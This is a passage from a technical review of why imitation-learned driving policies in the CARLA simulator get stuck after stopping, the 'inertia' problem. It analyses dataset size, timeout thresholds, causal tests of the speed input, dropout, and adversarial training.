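| | Dense | 24.67 | 12.67 | 16.67 | 37.33 |

The largest change is in the empty new town with new weather. The policy trained on 10 hours succeeded in 90.67% of drives and timed out in 4%, while the policy trained on 100 hours succeeded in 55.33% and timed out in 42%. Each percentage covers 150 drives (25 routes, two weather settings and three runs of the test), so timeouts rose from 6 to 63. Collisions fell from 8 to 4, so the added timeouts account for the entire drop in success.

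In the same town and weather, timeouts rose by 22 percentage points in regular traffic and 21 in dense traffic, but success fell by only 14 and 12 points because collisions also fell. Some of the cars that ran out of time might otherwise have crashed.

The timeout figures combine inertia failures, in which the car stopped for good, with drives that ran out of time for other reasons. Prakash and colleagues found that in dense traffic a car can run out of time through no error in its driving, for instance when other vehicles block the lane. They suggest setting the time limit at 1.5 or 2 times what the expert needs for the same route.

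An empty town has no queues or pedestrians to delay a car, so a timeout there means that the car stood still for a long time, drove extremely slowly or failed to follow its route. The separate count of inertia failures also rose with more data, so inertia probably explains most of the 63 timeouts, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

More data did little or no harm in many other settings. In the known town, both policies timed out in at most 3.33% of drives. In the new town with known weather, the policy trained on 100 hours succeeded more often and timed out less often on empty streets. Timeouts jumped only when the town and weather were both new.

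In the empty new town, the policy trained on 10 hours oddly succeeded more often in new weather (90.67%) than in known weather (66%). Codevilla and colleagues mention that earlier work had found the same kind of reversal, but they don't explain it. The choice of weather may be part of the reason. Prakash and colleagues tested policies in all ten weather settings outside the training data and found that results in the two NoCrash settings did not reflect the overall trend. The most striking result for inertia comes from those two settings in one small town.

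The three test runs also appear to use the same trained policy, because Codevilla and colleagues attribute the variation between them to randomness in the simulator. If so, the table compares one policy trained on 10 hours of data with one trained on 100, and another pair of seeds might give a different gap. The graph of inertia failures averages four seeds, so it is better evidence that the problem grows with data, but the table does show how large the effect can be.

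### The same policies at red lights

The policy trained on 100 hours might have stopped more often simply because it had become more careful about red lights. Red-light violations on empty streets give some support for this in the known town, where the policy trained on 10 hours crossed 47% of lights on red and the one trained on 100 hours crossed 27%. The policy trained on 100 hours still timed out in only 2.33% of drives there, so it must usually have started again after stopping.

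In the new town with new weather, red-light violations rose from 64% to 78% for the policy trained on 100 hours, which also ran out of time more often. This suggests that the policy often did not connect stopping and starting with the colour of the light.

However, the violation rate may be misleading. The researchers describe it as the percentage of times a car crossed a light on red. If the total includes only lights that the car crossed, it would leave out any stop where the car correctly waited at a red light and then never moved again. Inertia would then raise the violation rate by removing some correct stops from the total but no violations.

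### The same data can produce a hesitant or an aggressive driver

Factors other than the amount of data also affect how readily a policy stops. Codevilla and colleagues compared two CILRS policies that differed only in their random seed. Both had 10 hours of training data and ImageNet pre-training, and drove in dense traffic in the new town with new weather.

The first policy, S1, pressed the throttle harder and ended more drives by hitting other vehicles, often from behind. The second, S2, hit them less often and completed more drives, but it also timed out more and tended to stop even when there was no danger. Choosing the policy with the highest success rate could therefore mean choosing the one that hesitates more.

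To measure the effect of random seeds more broadly, the researchers trained the same network 12 times. They report a variance in success rate of 4% on empty streets, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic. Without ImageNet pretraining, the figures are 23%, 26% and 42%. They call these figures variances but interpret them as the amount by which the success rate can change, so the exact scale is unclear.

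If that interpretation is right, the 35-percentage-point fall on empty streets is far larger than the usual difference between seeds, but the 12-point fall in dense traffic could have come from a different pair of seeds with the same amount of data. Prakash and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting only the best seed because results vary so much between seeds.

The training data alone cannot explain the difference between S1 and S2. Both policies learned from the same waiting frames and starts, yet one stopped much more readily than the other. The data may lead a network to use the speed shortcut, but how strongly the network relies on it also depends on chance in training.

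### A small network that learned mostly to wait

Network size also mattered. The 2017 policy used a network with eight convolutional layers, which extract features from an image. When Codevilla and colleagues trained this network on CARLA100, it drove worse than it had with its original training data. They explain that the network was too small to learn the more complex actions and fitted only the segments in which the expert stands still at traffic lights.

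This is the study's most direct suggestion that waiting frames can dominate training. Unlike the original data, the new data contained many stops at red lights. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the waiting frames. The datasets also differ in size, traffic and driver, and the researchers do not report the network's error separately for waiting and moving frames.

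Networks with 18 and 34 layers did better than the eight-layer one, but a 50-layer network did significantly worse. Images of the networks' internal activity show the 34-layer network responding more selectively to traffic lights than the eight-layer one.

### Whether a lack of variety explains the effect

Codevilla and colleagues attribute the effect of dataset size to a lack of variety in the data. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so each extra hour mainly adds more examples of those behaviours, and rare events do not accumulate fast enough to balance them. When a car is stopped, the common behaviour is to keep waiting.

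The ratio of waiting frames to starting frames alone doesn't explain why inertia gets worse with more data. If the smaller datasets are fair samples of the full one, ten times as many hours contain about ten times as many of both. In the earlier red-light example, the best constant throttle is the same for one stop as for a thousand. Training also draws each batch at random from the whole dataset, so the network receives the two kinds of frame in about the same ratio whatever the dataset's size.

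Another possibility is that the network overfits to Town 1. Even at an average of 10 km/h, an expert driving for 100 hours covers 1,000 km, more than 300 times the length of the town's roads. The network could learn to use the appearance of particular junctions as a cue to start moving. A green light at a familiar junction would then raise the throttle enough to move the car, but at an unfamiliar junction the image would have less effect and the zero speed would keep the throttle low.

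This would explain why the policy trained on 100 hours rarely got stuck in Town 1 but often did in Town 2 with new weather. It would also fit the researchers' observation that their policies reacted better to vehicle models and colours that were common in the training data. But it does not explain why timeouts on the empty streets of Town 2 fell with more data when the weather was familiar.

The length of training may have changed along with the amount of data. The researchers stopped training when the error on two hours of recorded driving had risen at three checks. A larger dataset can delay that point and give the network longer to learn a shortcut. The checks were open-loop, which barely penalises a missed start, so they would not reliably stop training when inertia got worse.

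The experiment cannot separate these explanations because all the training data came from one town and one scripted expert. The researchers varied the hours of training data, but they did not vary the share of stationary frames at a fixed number of hours, or add a second town to test whether more variety would reduce inertia.

Later work shows that some of these untested factors matter. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) found that the expert's driving style significantly affects the policy that learns from it. It also selected frames by checking whether their targets differed from those of earlier frames, which reduced the size of a CARLA dataset without losing important information. This supports the idea that many extra frames add little, but it does not show that they cause inertia.

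Prakash and colleagues came closer to testing the mix of frames. When they selected extra training data by how uncertain the network was, they got a disproportionate number of braking frames. The policy trained on this data braked too much and often timed out. This suggests that the mix matters, but their selection method also changed other features of the data, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of stationary frames.

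### Differences between the published versions

Codevilla and colleagues released the study as a preprint in April 2019 and published it later that year at ICCV, a computer vision conference. The main results are the same in both versions. In the conference version, they added that the new training data include stops at red lights, and that existing remedies for such biases need more informative intermediate representations, meaning that the network has to extract more useful information from the image before it chooses an action.

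The conference paper omits the breakdown of how drives ended, which appears in the preprint's appendix and in Codevilla's thesis. It also omits the comparison of data amounts without ImageNet, the red-light violations and the small network's results. It shows that inertia increased with more data, but not that timeouts rose from 4% to 42%.

The column labels for two competing methods, CAL and MT, also appear to be swapped in the appendix table, because the figures match the main results only with the labels reversed. The CILRS figures agree with the main results to within one percentage point, so the error does not affect the comparison between 10 and 100 hours.

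## Measuring the problem and telling it from other causes of standing still

To count inertia failures separately from other timeouts, researchers need a rule for which standstills to include. The rules in use set thresholds between 8 and 180 seconds, and all of them can wrongly include a car that is right to wait.

### Thresholds of 8, 15 and 180 seconds

Codevilla and colleagues' 2019 rule requires at least 8 seconds without movement or throttle before the time limit. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) drops the throttle condition and requires almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before the time limit. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, ends a route with the event "agent blocked" if the agent "doesn't take any actions for 180 simulation seconds", counted in simulated time rather than on the computer's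 clock. This wording is the same in *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

The throttle condition affects which borderline cases are counted. On a strict reading, the 2019 rule excludes a stuck car whose throttle rises at a green light but not enough to move it, even though the count is meant to capture such failures. The 2021 rule counts that car, but it also counts a car pushing against a kerb at full throttle.

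Eight seconds is also about as long as an ordinary stop at a red light in the NoCrash test. A car that is already late and reaches a red light just before time runs out can therefore meet the speed and throttle conditions while behaving correctly. This should be rare on empty streets, where the time limit is generous, but in dense traffic a blocked lane can both use up the time and keep the car stopped at the end. The 2019 wording is also unclear about whether the standstill has to last until the time limit. If it can come earlier, a car that waited at one long red light and later got lost would count too.

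A 15-second threshold excludes most stops at these lights but not stops in traffic jams. Samsami and colleagues tested in busy towns and left the colour of the light out of their model's input because they usually saw at least one other car ahead near a traffic light. Their inertia rate therefore mostly measures whether a car moves off with the traffic around it, so it is not directly comparable with the 2019 rate.

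With a threshold of 180 seconds, neither an ordinary red light nor a long hesitation is likely to count as a blocked event. A car could wait two minutes at each of three green lights without triggering one, though it might lose points under a separate rule for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. Some competition scenarios can also hold a car up indefinitely, and the CARLA Leaderboard releases it only after 4 minutes. If the car stayed motionless throughout, the rules, read literally, would end its route a minute before that release.

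Some entrants had a reason to stop on purpose. A blocked vehicle receives no separate penalty in the driving score and loses only the credit for the rest of the route. According to a CARLA Leaderboard notice about changes from March 2025, participants had learned to end a run early because driving on risked more points than it gained.

Suppose a car hits four other vehicles at even intervals along its route. Under the version 1.0 formula, each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, so the car scores 18 if it stops halfway, after two collisions, and 13 if it finishes. Version 2.1 divides the completed percentage by 1 plus 0.7 per collision, which gives 21 for stopping halfway and 26 for finishing. In results from before the change, a blocked car may therefore have stopped as a strategy to score higher.

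A rule can also account for the car's surroundings. Foretellix's *Unplanned Standing*, part of the documentation for a commercial testing tool, describes a check that flags a car moving at less than 1 km/h and barely accelerating, unless something justifies the stop. By default, the tool searches up to 10 metres ahead for a stopped object, a pedestrian near the car's path, a red light, a stop or yield sign, or a junction where the car is driving through or giving way. An active turn signal also counts as a justification. These exceptions exclude most lawful waits, but they may also make the check miss some cars that are really stuck. A car stuck at a green light is usually within 10 metres of a junction, so the tool could treat it as giving way.

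A stricter alternative in CARLA would be to run the scripted expert alongside the policy and count only the seconds when the expert would press the throttle and the policy does not. This would exclude waits at red lights and in queues without a time threshold.

Published inertia rates also need checking against the overall results. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, reports that under the 8-second rule, 40% of the baseline's drives on empty streets in new weather failed through inertia. But the baseline completed 72% of those drives, so at most 28% can have failed. All six of the paper's inertia rates for new weather are exactly twice the corresponding timeout rates, which suggests a calculation error. The timeout rates, 20% in this case, are safer to use.

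### Why an inertia rate needs a collision rate beside it

A car can avoid inertia by never stopping. Samsami and colleagues included such a car as a baseline, which followed the path planned by DIM, an earlier imitation model, at a constant speed. On 100 tasks in each of two towns, it had an inertia rate of 0% but collided with another car in 71% of tasks. Because a policy can reduce one failure by increasing the other, they added the two rates and compared models on this total error rate.

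The table shows their results for the baseline (DIM), a related model (RIP), their own causal model (CIM), and a variant of CIM whose internal variables are less cleanly separated. The training data came from Town 1.

| Policy | Town 1: inertia | Town 1: collision | Town 1: total | Town 2: inertia | Town 2: collision | Town 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 71% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
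| DIM | 40% | 25% | 65% | 30% | 44% | 74% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 77% | 43% | 40% | 83% |
| CIM | 6% | 14% | 20% | 7% | 31% | 38% |
| CIM variant | 77% | 4% | 81% | 68% | 12% | 78% |

(The last total is as published, though its two parts add up to 80%.)

CIM has lower rates of both collisions and inertia failures than DIM and RIP in both towns, so it does better than them however the two failures are weighted. The weighting does affect other comparisons. When the two count equally, the car that never slows down does better than RIP in Town 1 and better than both DIM and RIP in Town 2, but all three results would reverse if a collision counted as much as one and a half inertia failures.

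Weighting collisions more heavily favours cars that hardly drive. The CIM variant collided in only 4% of tasks in Town 1, mainly because it was stuck in 77% of them. If a collision counted twice as much as an inertia failure, this variant would rank above DIM. In Town 2, it would rank above the full CIM if a collision counted more than about 3.2 times as much.

No single weighting of standing still against collisions is right for every purpose. A stationary car at a green light delays traffic and may lead to a rear-end crash, while a collision can range from a scrape to a death. The collision rate used by Samsami and colleagues does not account for severity and counts only collisions with other cars, not with pedestrians.

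The two rates also affect each other. A drive that ends in a collision after one minute can't get stuck in the second minute, so a change that only prevents crashes gives the car more chances to get stuck. The constant-speed car had no inertia failures because it never had to restart. A more informative measure would divide the number of successful restarts by the number of stops after which the way became clear, so that the constant-speed car would have no score instead of a perfect one.

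Driving speed can also distort a comparison. Earlier evaluations had reported a strong trade-off between comfort and driving score. In their study of Bench2Drive's comfort score, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues could no longer detect it after they corrected the comfort measure and compared models at the same driving speed. Comparing inertia and collision rates at the same speed could also help, since slow driving can reduce collisions while increasing inertia.

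### Mistaking a green light for a red one

Even when a standstill is counted correctly, the speed input may not be the cause. If a network mistakes a green light for a red one, the car waits indefinitely because it is correctly following the rule for a red light. Removing the speed input would not help, but better image processing might.

Cultrera and colleagues looked for such errors in a model they had trained to make an explicit stop-or-go prediction. The model divides each camera image into 72 regions and describes each with a list of numbers, its features. It also computes attention weights, which determine how much each region contributes to the prediction. The researchers took the most heavily weighted region in the stuck car's view, found the regions in the training images with the most similar features, and looked at what those regions showed.

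They applied this to 50 episodes in which the car remained stuck at a traffic light. When the light was green, the closest matches included a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%, for a total of 77%. They conclude that apparent inertia may be a "hallucination" by the image-processing layers.

The features come from layers that process the image before the network combines it with the car's speed, so the zero speed reading at that moment can't have caused a green light to match red ones. These matches are good evidence that misperception happens, but weaker evidence that it kept the cars still, because the later layers may rely on details that the similarity search gives little weight. In one example of a correct start, all the matches were green lights, but the paper doesn't report how often red lights appear among the matches when the car starts correctly.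 Without that rate, it's hard to judge how unusual 56% is.

The percentages also can't be simple shares of the 50 episodes, since 3% of 50 is 1.5. These failures remained after the researchers had trained the model to reduce inertia. If that training weakened the speed shortcut, visual errors would make up a larger share of these failures than of an ordinary policy's. The remaining 23% of cases, which matched no reason for stopping, could be inertia in the original sense or something else.

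Both explanations can also apply to the same car. Recognizing the light does little to improve the predictions of a network that uses the speed shortcut, so the shortcut may cause poor perception, even though poor perception would count as a separate cause in the retrieval test.

### Changing the input and watching the output

A more direct way to find out what a policy relies on is to change one input and keep the others fixed, as Chuang and colleagues did when they replaced a moving car's earlier frames with copies of the current one. Their measure was

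N(v > 0, π(õ) > 0, π(do(õ)) = 0) / N(v > 0, π(õ) > 0)

Here N is the number of recorded frames that meet the conditions, v is the car's speed, õ is the real sequence of frames and do(õ) is the sequence of copies. The result is the share of "keep going" outputs that the copies turned into stops.

The share was 40.88% for a plain policy with several frames as input, 22.96% for a policy trained with extra weight on changepoints, and 16.18% for the researchers' own method, which limits how much the policy can learn from its past actions. The policies with lower shares also drove better. In dense traffic in the training town, the three policies completed 34.1, 41.9 and 52.0 drives out of 100, respectively.

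In a second test, Chuang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the previous action from each policy's internal features. Its squared error was 0.0483 for the plain policy, 0.0504 for the changepoint-weighted one and 0.0750 for their own. The first two policies held almost the same amount of information about the previous action, yet the changepoint-weighted one switched to stopping far less often. A policy can therefore hold information about its past motion without relying on it heavily, and a test of what the features contain would not measure that reliance.

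However, the repeated-frame test covers only moving cars. It shows that appearing to stand still can make a policy stop, but not that the same appearance keeps a stopped car from starting. To show that, researchers would need to take a stopped car with a clear road ahead and feed it frames that make it appear to be rolling.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, altered the speed reading itself in an open-loop test on the nuScenes recordings. They compared VAD-tiny, a small version of the camera-based planner VAD, with a version they had trained to rely less on misleading correlations. The table gives the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds and the percentage of plans that would have led to a collision.

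| Speed given to the model | VAD-tiny: path error | VAD-tiny: collisions | CausalVAD: path error | CausalVAD: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.74 m | 0.44% | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.02% | 4.80 m | 1.20% |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m | 0.99% | 2.84 m | 0.29% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 m | 1.67% | 3.26 m | 0.88% |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 11.62% | 6.01 m | 5.19% |

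Tang and colleagues interpret the smaller errors as a sign that their training reduced the model's dependence on speed. The difference between the models is large at 100 metres per second (360 km/h) but less clear at zero, the speed that matters most for inertia. At zero, the error grew to 9.4 times its normal size for VAD-tiny and 8.9 times for CausalVAD, so the relative increase was nearly the same.

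A large error at zero speed also does not mean that a model planned to stand still. A stationary plan falls behind a steadily moving car in proportion to time, so its error after three seconds should be well over twice its error after one. For VAD-tiny, the error rose only from 5.16 to 8.66 metres. The false speed reading seems to have distorted the plan in one or more other ways.

A good planner should change its path when the speed reading changes, because a car travelling at half the speed can't cover the same distance in the next second. The test scores every plan against the original recording, so it counts even a sensible adjustment as an error. It measures how much a model uses its speed input, but it can't separate proper use from a harmful shortcut.

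### Testing speed and the traffic light separately

Telling inertia from misperception requires knowing how the policy responds to the traffic light, but neither experiment changed the light. In a simulator, a researcher can vary both the light and the car's speed. The following procedure is for a policy that receives one image and the car's speed.

1. Save the scene in which the car is stuck at a green light with a clear road ahead. Render the same view twice, once with the light green and once with it red.
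2. Keep the green image fixed and raise the speed input from zero to about 10 km/h in small steps, recording the throttle output each time.
3. Set the speed input back to zero, switch between the green and red images, and record the throttle for each.
4. Switch between the two images again with the speed input at 10 km/h.

The last step is needed because a policy that ignores the light at zero speed may still respond to it when moving. The table gives hypothetical throttle outputs for three stuck cars, each of which needs 0.2 to start rolling.

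| Green, 0 km/h | Red, 0 km/h | Green, 10 km/h | Red, 10 km/h | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | The network distinguishes the colours, but zero speed suppresses its response |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The network misreads the light or finds another reason to stop |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The network ignores the light and follows speed alone |

To investigate the second case further, the researcher could remove other objects from the scene one at a time and see whether the throttle rises. If the policy outputs waypoints, the researcher can measure the planned distance instead.

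Changing only the speed input is a fair test for a single-image policy, but a policy that receives several frames would get frames that contradict the speed input. To test that policy, the researcher would have to render a new sequence for each speed, always ending with the car in the same position.

The researcher can then check the result with the policy driving the car. While the car is stopped at the green light, the researcher gives the policy a false speed reading of 5 km/h for a second or two, then restores the true one. If the car pulls away and keeps going, the zero reading was keeping it stopped. The researcher repeats the test at a red light as a control, because a policy that also drives off there is responding to the speed reading regardless of the light.

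## What happens when speed or past motion is hidden from the policy

Researchers have removed the speed input from driving policies so that a reading of zero could not keep the car stopped. Cars still got stuck without it, and some policies drove much worse. A policy that receives several frames can also infer the car's speed from them, so other methods try to blur or remove that information inside the network.

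### A policy without a speed input can still get stuck

*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that combines images from three cameras with a laser scan of the surroundings. All the readings come from a single moment, so the policy can't work out the car's speed from earlier frames, and in its standard form it has no speed input either. It outputs waypoints to a separate controller, which has a creep rule that moves the car forward briefly after a long standstill.

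The researchers switched the creep rule on and off, and trained a version of the policy that receives the current speed. They tested each combination in CARLA on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in very dense traffic. An infraction score of 1 means the car committed no infractions.

| Speed input | Creep rule | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.35 | 78.28% | 0.63 |
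| No | Yes | 56.68 | 92.28% | 0.62 |
| Yes | No | 37.34 | 64.27% | 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | 45.35 | 86.22% | 0.52 |

For cars whose policy had no speed input, the creep rule raised route completion by 14 percentage points and left the infraction score almost unchanged. The rule acts only after a car has been stopped for nearly a minute, so these cars must have been standing still for long periods. Chitta and colleagues suggest that another factor, such as an imbalance in the training data, may contribute heavily to the inertia problem.

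They don't explain how an imbalance would affect a policy that sees only one moment, but their recording method suggests one possibility. Their expert normally drives at 4 metres per second and they save two frames a second, so a car that passes a stop line on green produces about one frame every 2 metres. A car that waits there for 30 seconds produces 60 frames from the same spot. The view from a stop line, or from close behind another car, can then predict standing still much as a speed of zero does.

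The creep rule's 14-point gain probably does not come only from overcoming inertia. Traffic also blocks some cars in this test, so part of the gain may come from pushing through gridlock. The scripted expert is given the colour of every light, yet it completed only 88.67% of the route distance, and the simulator recorded it as blocked 0.13 times per kilometre. With the creep rule, the policy got further than the expert it had learned from.

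Adding the speed input made the results worse. Without the creep rule, route completion fell by another 14 points and the infraction score hardly changed, as one would expect if the cars stood still for longer. The creep rule recovered most of the lost distance, but infractions increased. With both the speed input and the creep rule, the driving score was only 45.35, slightly below that of the policy with neither.

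The size of this effect is uncertain. Chitta and colleagues trained the standard policy three times, and its driving score with the creep rule ranged from 49.49 to 56.68. The table shows the best of the three. They trained the version that takes speed as an input just once, and it scored about 4 points below the worst standard run. Even a single trained network scored from 44.15 to 59.45 when they repeated the test. The results are consistent with a policy that already tends to stay stopped and does so more when it is given its speed, but they don't show how much each cause contributes.

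### Why some policies need to know their speed

Hiding the speed had a very different effect on policies that output pedal commands. In 2021, Wen and colleagues trained policies on CARLA100 with and without the speed reading. Some policies received only the current frame, and others also received the previous six. The table shows the results per 100 drives in dense NoCrash traffic.

| Frames | Speed input | Successes | Collisions | Average speed |
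|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | Yes | 42.7 | 48.4 | 15.6 km/h |
| Current only | No | 9.2 | 84.7 | 35.2 km/h |
| Current and six earlier | Yes | 33.0 | 52.1 | 11.8 km/h |
| Current and six earlier | No | 25.7 | 60.9 | 15.5 km/h |

The single-frame policy without a speed input did not stall. It drove more than twice as fast as before and crashed in most drives, presumably because it couldn't tell when it was already going fast enough. Its successes fell from 42.7 to 9.2, which shows how useful the speed input is for driving in general, but not whether hiding it helps a stopped car start. Many drives also ended in a crash before the car had much chance to get stuck.

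TransFuser could probably do without the speed input because its network outputs waypoints and a separate controller operates the pedals. Hiding speed is therefore a more realistic remedy for policies that output waypoints or target speeds.

The policy with earlier frames gives better evidence about standing still, because it drove at a normal speed both with and without the speed reading. Wen and colleagues did not list timeouts, but a NoCrash drive that ends in neither success nor a collision has usually run out of time. Subtracting successes and collisions leaves about 15 such drives per 100 with the speed reading and 13 without it. Hiding the speed barely changed the number of these drives, while collisions rose by about 9 per 100.

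Earlier frames appear to have replaced much of the information lost when the speed reading was removed. On held-out recordings, removing it raised the single-frame policy's error from 0.015 to 0.050, but raised the error of the policy with earlier frames only from 0.014 to 0.021.

Hiding the speed did not reduce signs of copying either. Wen and colleagues took a policy that sees earlier frames and predicted its next action from its past actions. The prediction error was 0.0097 when the policy received the speed reading and 0.0074 when it did not. Its actions were even easier to predict without the speed, so this indirect measure gives no sign that hiding the speed made the policy respond more to the road.

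### How successive frames reveal the speed

As a car approaches an object, the object looks larger in each frame. At speed v and distance Z, the object's width in the image grows by a fraction of about vΔt/Z over a short time Δt. At 1 metre per second and 10 metres away, the growth is about 1% in a tenth of a second and about 6% over 0.6 seconds. A network that can estimate the distance can infer the speed from this growth.

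Recognising a standstill is even easier, because it requires no estimate of distance. In the 2021 experiments, the network received all the frames stacked together, so its first layer could subtract one frame from another. If the car is at rest and nothing else moves, the difference is close to zero everywhere. The network can therefore use a very simple calculation to detect zero speed, the speed that matters most for the inertia problem.

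A policy that can infer speed from successive frames can also infer the previous action, because a change in speed shows whether the driver was accelerating or braking. In a 2020 study of simulated robots, Wen and colleagues removed velocities and forces from the inputs, leaving only joint positions. The policies could still infer and repeat the previous action from two successive sets of positions.

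The training method can even encourage a network to infer its speed. Chuang and colleagues withheld the speed reading, but their standard policy also had to predict the car's speed, so training rewarded it for working out the speed from the frames. Cars driven by this policy often stopped for an obstacle and never restarted, and in dense traffic in the training town it timed out in 36.1 of 100 drives.

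Wen and colleagues saw similar failures in 2021 in a much simpler simulation, with one car, a straight road and a single traffic light. The policies received only images. A policy that also received earlier frames sometimes stopped at a seemingly random place and did not start again. This was rare, since the policy still completed 95.1% of its drives, compared with 97.2% for a single-frame policy. The failure can therefore occur without a speed input, other traffic or complicated scenery.

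### Dropping out or blurring past motion

A less drastic approach is to hide past motion only some of the time. *ChauffeurNet* used dropout to remove the car's past motion from randomly chosen training examples, so the network had to predict the right action in those examples from the current scene. On the road, it received the full history.

Dropout ensures that the network learns something from the scene, but it doesn't make copying less accurate when the history is present. A network could learn to rely on the scene when the history is missing and to copy when the history is available. The history is always available during a drive, so such a network would still copy.

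In CARLA, dropout of earlier frames hardly changed the number of successful drives. In 2021, Wen and colleagues measured 34.0 successes per 100 drives with dropout and 33.0 without it for policies that had a speed input. When they withheld speed, they measured 25.3 with dropout and 25.7 without. Chuang and colleagues, who also withheld speed, measured 35.6 with dropout and 34.1 without. Both groups concluded that dropout does not solve the copycat problem.

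The success counts were similar, but the drives failed in different ways. In the tests by Chuang and colleagues, dropout reduced timeouts from 36.1 to 20.3 per 100 drives but raised collisions from 30.2 to 45.3. The figures from 2021 show the same pattern. With a speed input, drives that ended in neither success nor a collision fell from about 15 to 6, while collisions rose from 52.1 to 60.2. Dropout may therefore have made the cars more likely to move, but no better at moving only when it was safe. The plain policy's timeout rate varied by about 14 drives between training runs, so the pattern is stronger evidence than any single figure.

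The same idea can be applied to the speed reading itself, but the replacement value matters. Suppose the car is at rest in 20% of the training frames, and dropout replaces the speed with zero in half of all frames. Zero then appears in every stationary frame and in half of the moving ones, or 60% of all frames. Only a third of the zeros now come from a stationary car, so a zero is a much weaker predictor of what the expert will do. If dropout instead inserts the average speed, a zero still means that the car is at rest, and the link between zero speed and no acceleration remains.

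Another option is to add random noise, usually Gaussian, to the speed reading during training. A small amount would probably not help a stopped car. In the earlier red-light example, the 300 waiting frames and 5 starting frames all have speeds close to zero, and their average throttle is 0.011. If the noise makes all speeds below 1 metre per second indistinguishable, this group gains 7 more frames in which the expert is pulling away. The average throttle rises only to (12 × 0.7) / 312, or 0.027, which is still too little to move the car.

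Much stronger noise would make stationary frames harder to distinguish from ordinary driving and weaken the shortcut further. It would also hide whether the car is travelling at 20 or 40 km/h, information that a policy controlling the pedals needs. Adding noise therefore involves the same trade-off as removing the speed input completely.

### Hidden inputs that return by another route

A network often has several inputs that carry nearly the same information. In Lee's November 2026 drone study, when the last command was withheld, the policy copied the measured velocity instead. Lee then tested further changes after collecting more training data, in which an expert labelled the situations that earlier policies had reached.

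The table compares four of these policies. The middle columns show how much the next command changed, in metres per second, when Lee replaced one input with its value from another recorded frame. The last column shows the share of 180 forest missions the drone completed without extra safety software.

| Training | Last command replaced | Velocity replaced | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of new data, all inputs | 0.93 | 0.31 | 12.8% |
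| Three rounds, last command withheld | Not an input | 1.10 | 11.1% |
| Three rounds, last command and velocity withheld | 0.33 | Not an input | 13.3% |
| Three rounds, both replaced by their average in half of the frames | 0.83 | 0.16 | 15.6% |

Withholding both inputs made the policy respond much more to the camera image. Replacing the image changed its command by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.01 for the original policy. But it matched the expert less often, choosing the same manoeuvre in 78.3% of held-out frames instead of 98.0%. The last command still had some influence, because another part of the system used it to forecast what would happen next and passed the forecast to the policy.

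When Lee used dropout to randomly replace both inputs with their average values, the policy became less sensitive to velocity but kept most of its dependence on the last command. No policy in the table did better than one trained with all inputs on a single round of new data, which completed 21.1% of missions. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little.

These results concern reliance on motion inputs in general. Most of the failed missions ended in crashes, and Lee did not test whether a hovering drone would set off again. In cars, as in drones, it is difficult to find every input from which a network can recover its past motion.

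Driving planners tested on recordings show a similar reliance on speed or past motion. For example, Li and colleagues' 2023 network matched a leading planner without any camera images, although an open-loop score can't measure whether a planner would restart. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, point to similar findings for planners built on vision-language models, which process images and text together.

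Oh and Lee also tested whether written reasoning makes such a model base its decisions more on what it sees. They trained models on videos of accidents to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping the same speed. Some models first had to explain how the accident could have been avoided. In one model, this raised the share of correct decisions to stop from 21.7% to 45.7%, but lowered the share of correct decisions to keep going from 59.3% to 45.1%.

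The reasoning made the models more cautious without changing which parts of the image they attended to. When Oh and Lee masked an object in the video, the decisions changed about equally often whether or not that object had caused the accident. The models did not control a car, so the study provides no direct evidence on restarting. It does suggest that having a planner generate reasoning does not reliably remove a shortcut, and that the added caution could make unnecessary stops more likely.

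### Removing the previous action with an adversary

A researcher can give the network the full history instead of hiding an input, and train it to discard the information that makes copying possible. In 2020, Wen and colleagues did this with three networks. An encoder E compresses the observation history into a short list of numbers, eₜ. A decoder F computes the action aₜ from this summary. A third network, the adversary D, learns to predict the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the summary, while the encoder learns to make that prediction difficult.

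Removing everything about the previous action would go too far. While a car waits at a red light, the previous and current actions are the same, so a summary that reveals nothing about one can't reveal the other. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current action. The encoder then has no reason to remove information that the two actions share, and has to hide only what the summary reveals about the previous action beyond that. The full objective is

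min over E and F, max over D: 𝔼[ℓ(F(eₜ), aₜ)] + λ·KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α·ℓ(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

The first term is the usual imitation error. The second is an information bottleneck, which penalizes the information that the encoder passes on by measuring how far the distribution of the summary, p(eₜ), is from standard random noise. In the last term, μₜ is the summary before the encoder adds noise, and ℓ measures the adversary's error. The adversary is trained to reduce that error, and the encoder is trained to increase it. The constants λ and α set the weights of the two added terms.

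In the red-light example, the penalty takes effect when the car starts moving. During the wait, the adversary can already infer from the current action that the previous throttle was zero, so the summary reveals nothing more. The expert then holds the throttle at 0.7 for five frames. The previous throttle was 0 on the first of these frames and 0.7 on the other four. If the summary recorded the last action, the adversary could pick out the first frame. The encoder therefore has to make that frame, where a copying policy fails, look like the four after it.

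The penalty may also be weak because it depends on so few frames. If the summary contains no extra information, the adversary's best prediction on the five starting frames is the average, 0.56. Its squared error, averaged over all 305 frames, is then only about 0.0013, which is the most the encoder can gain by hiding the previous action, before multiplying by α.

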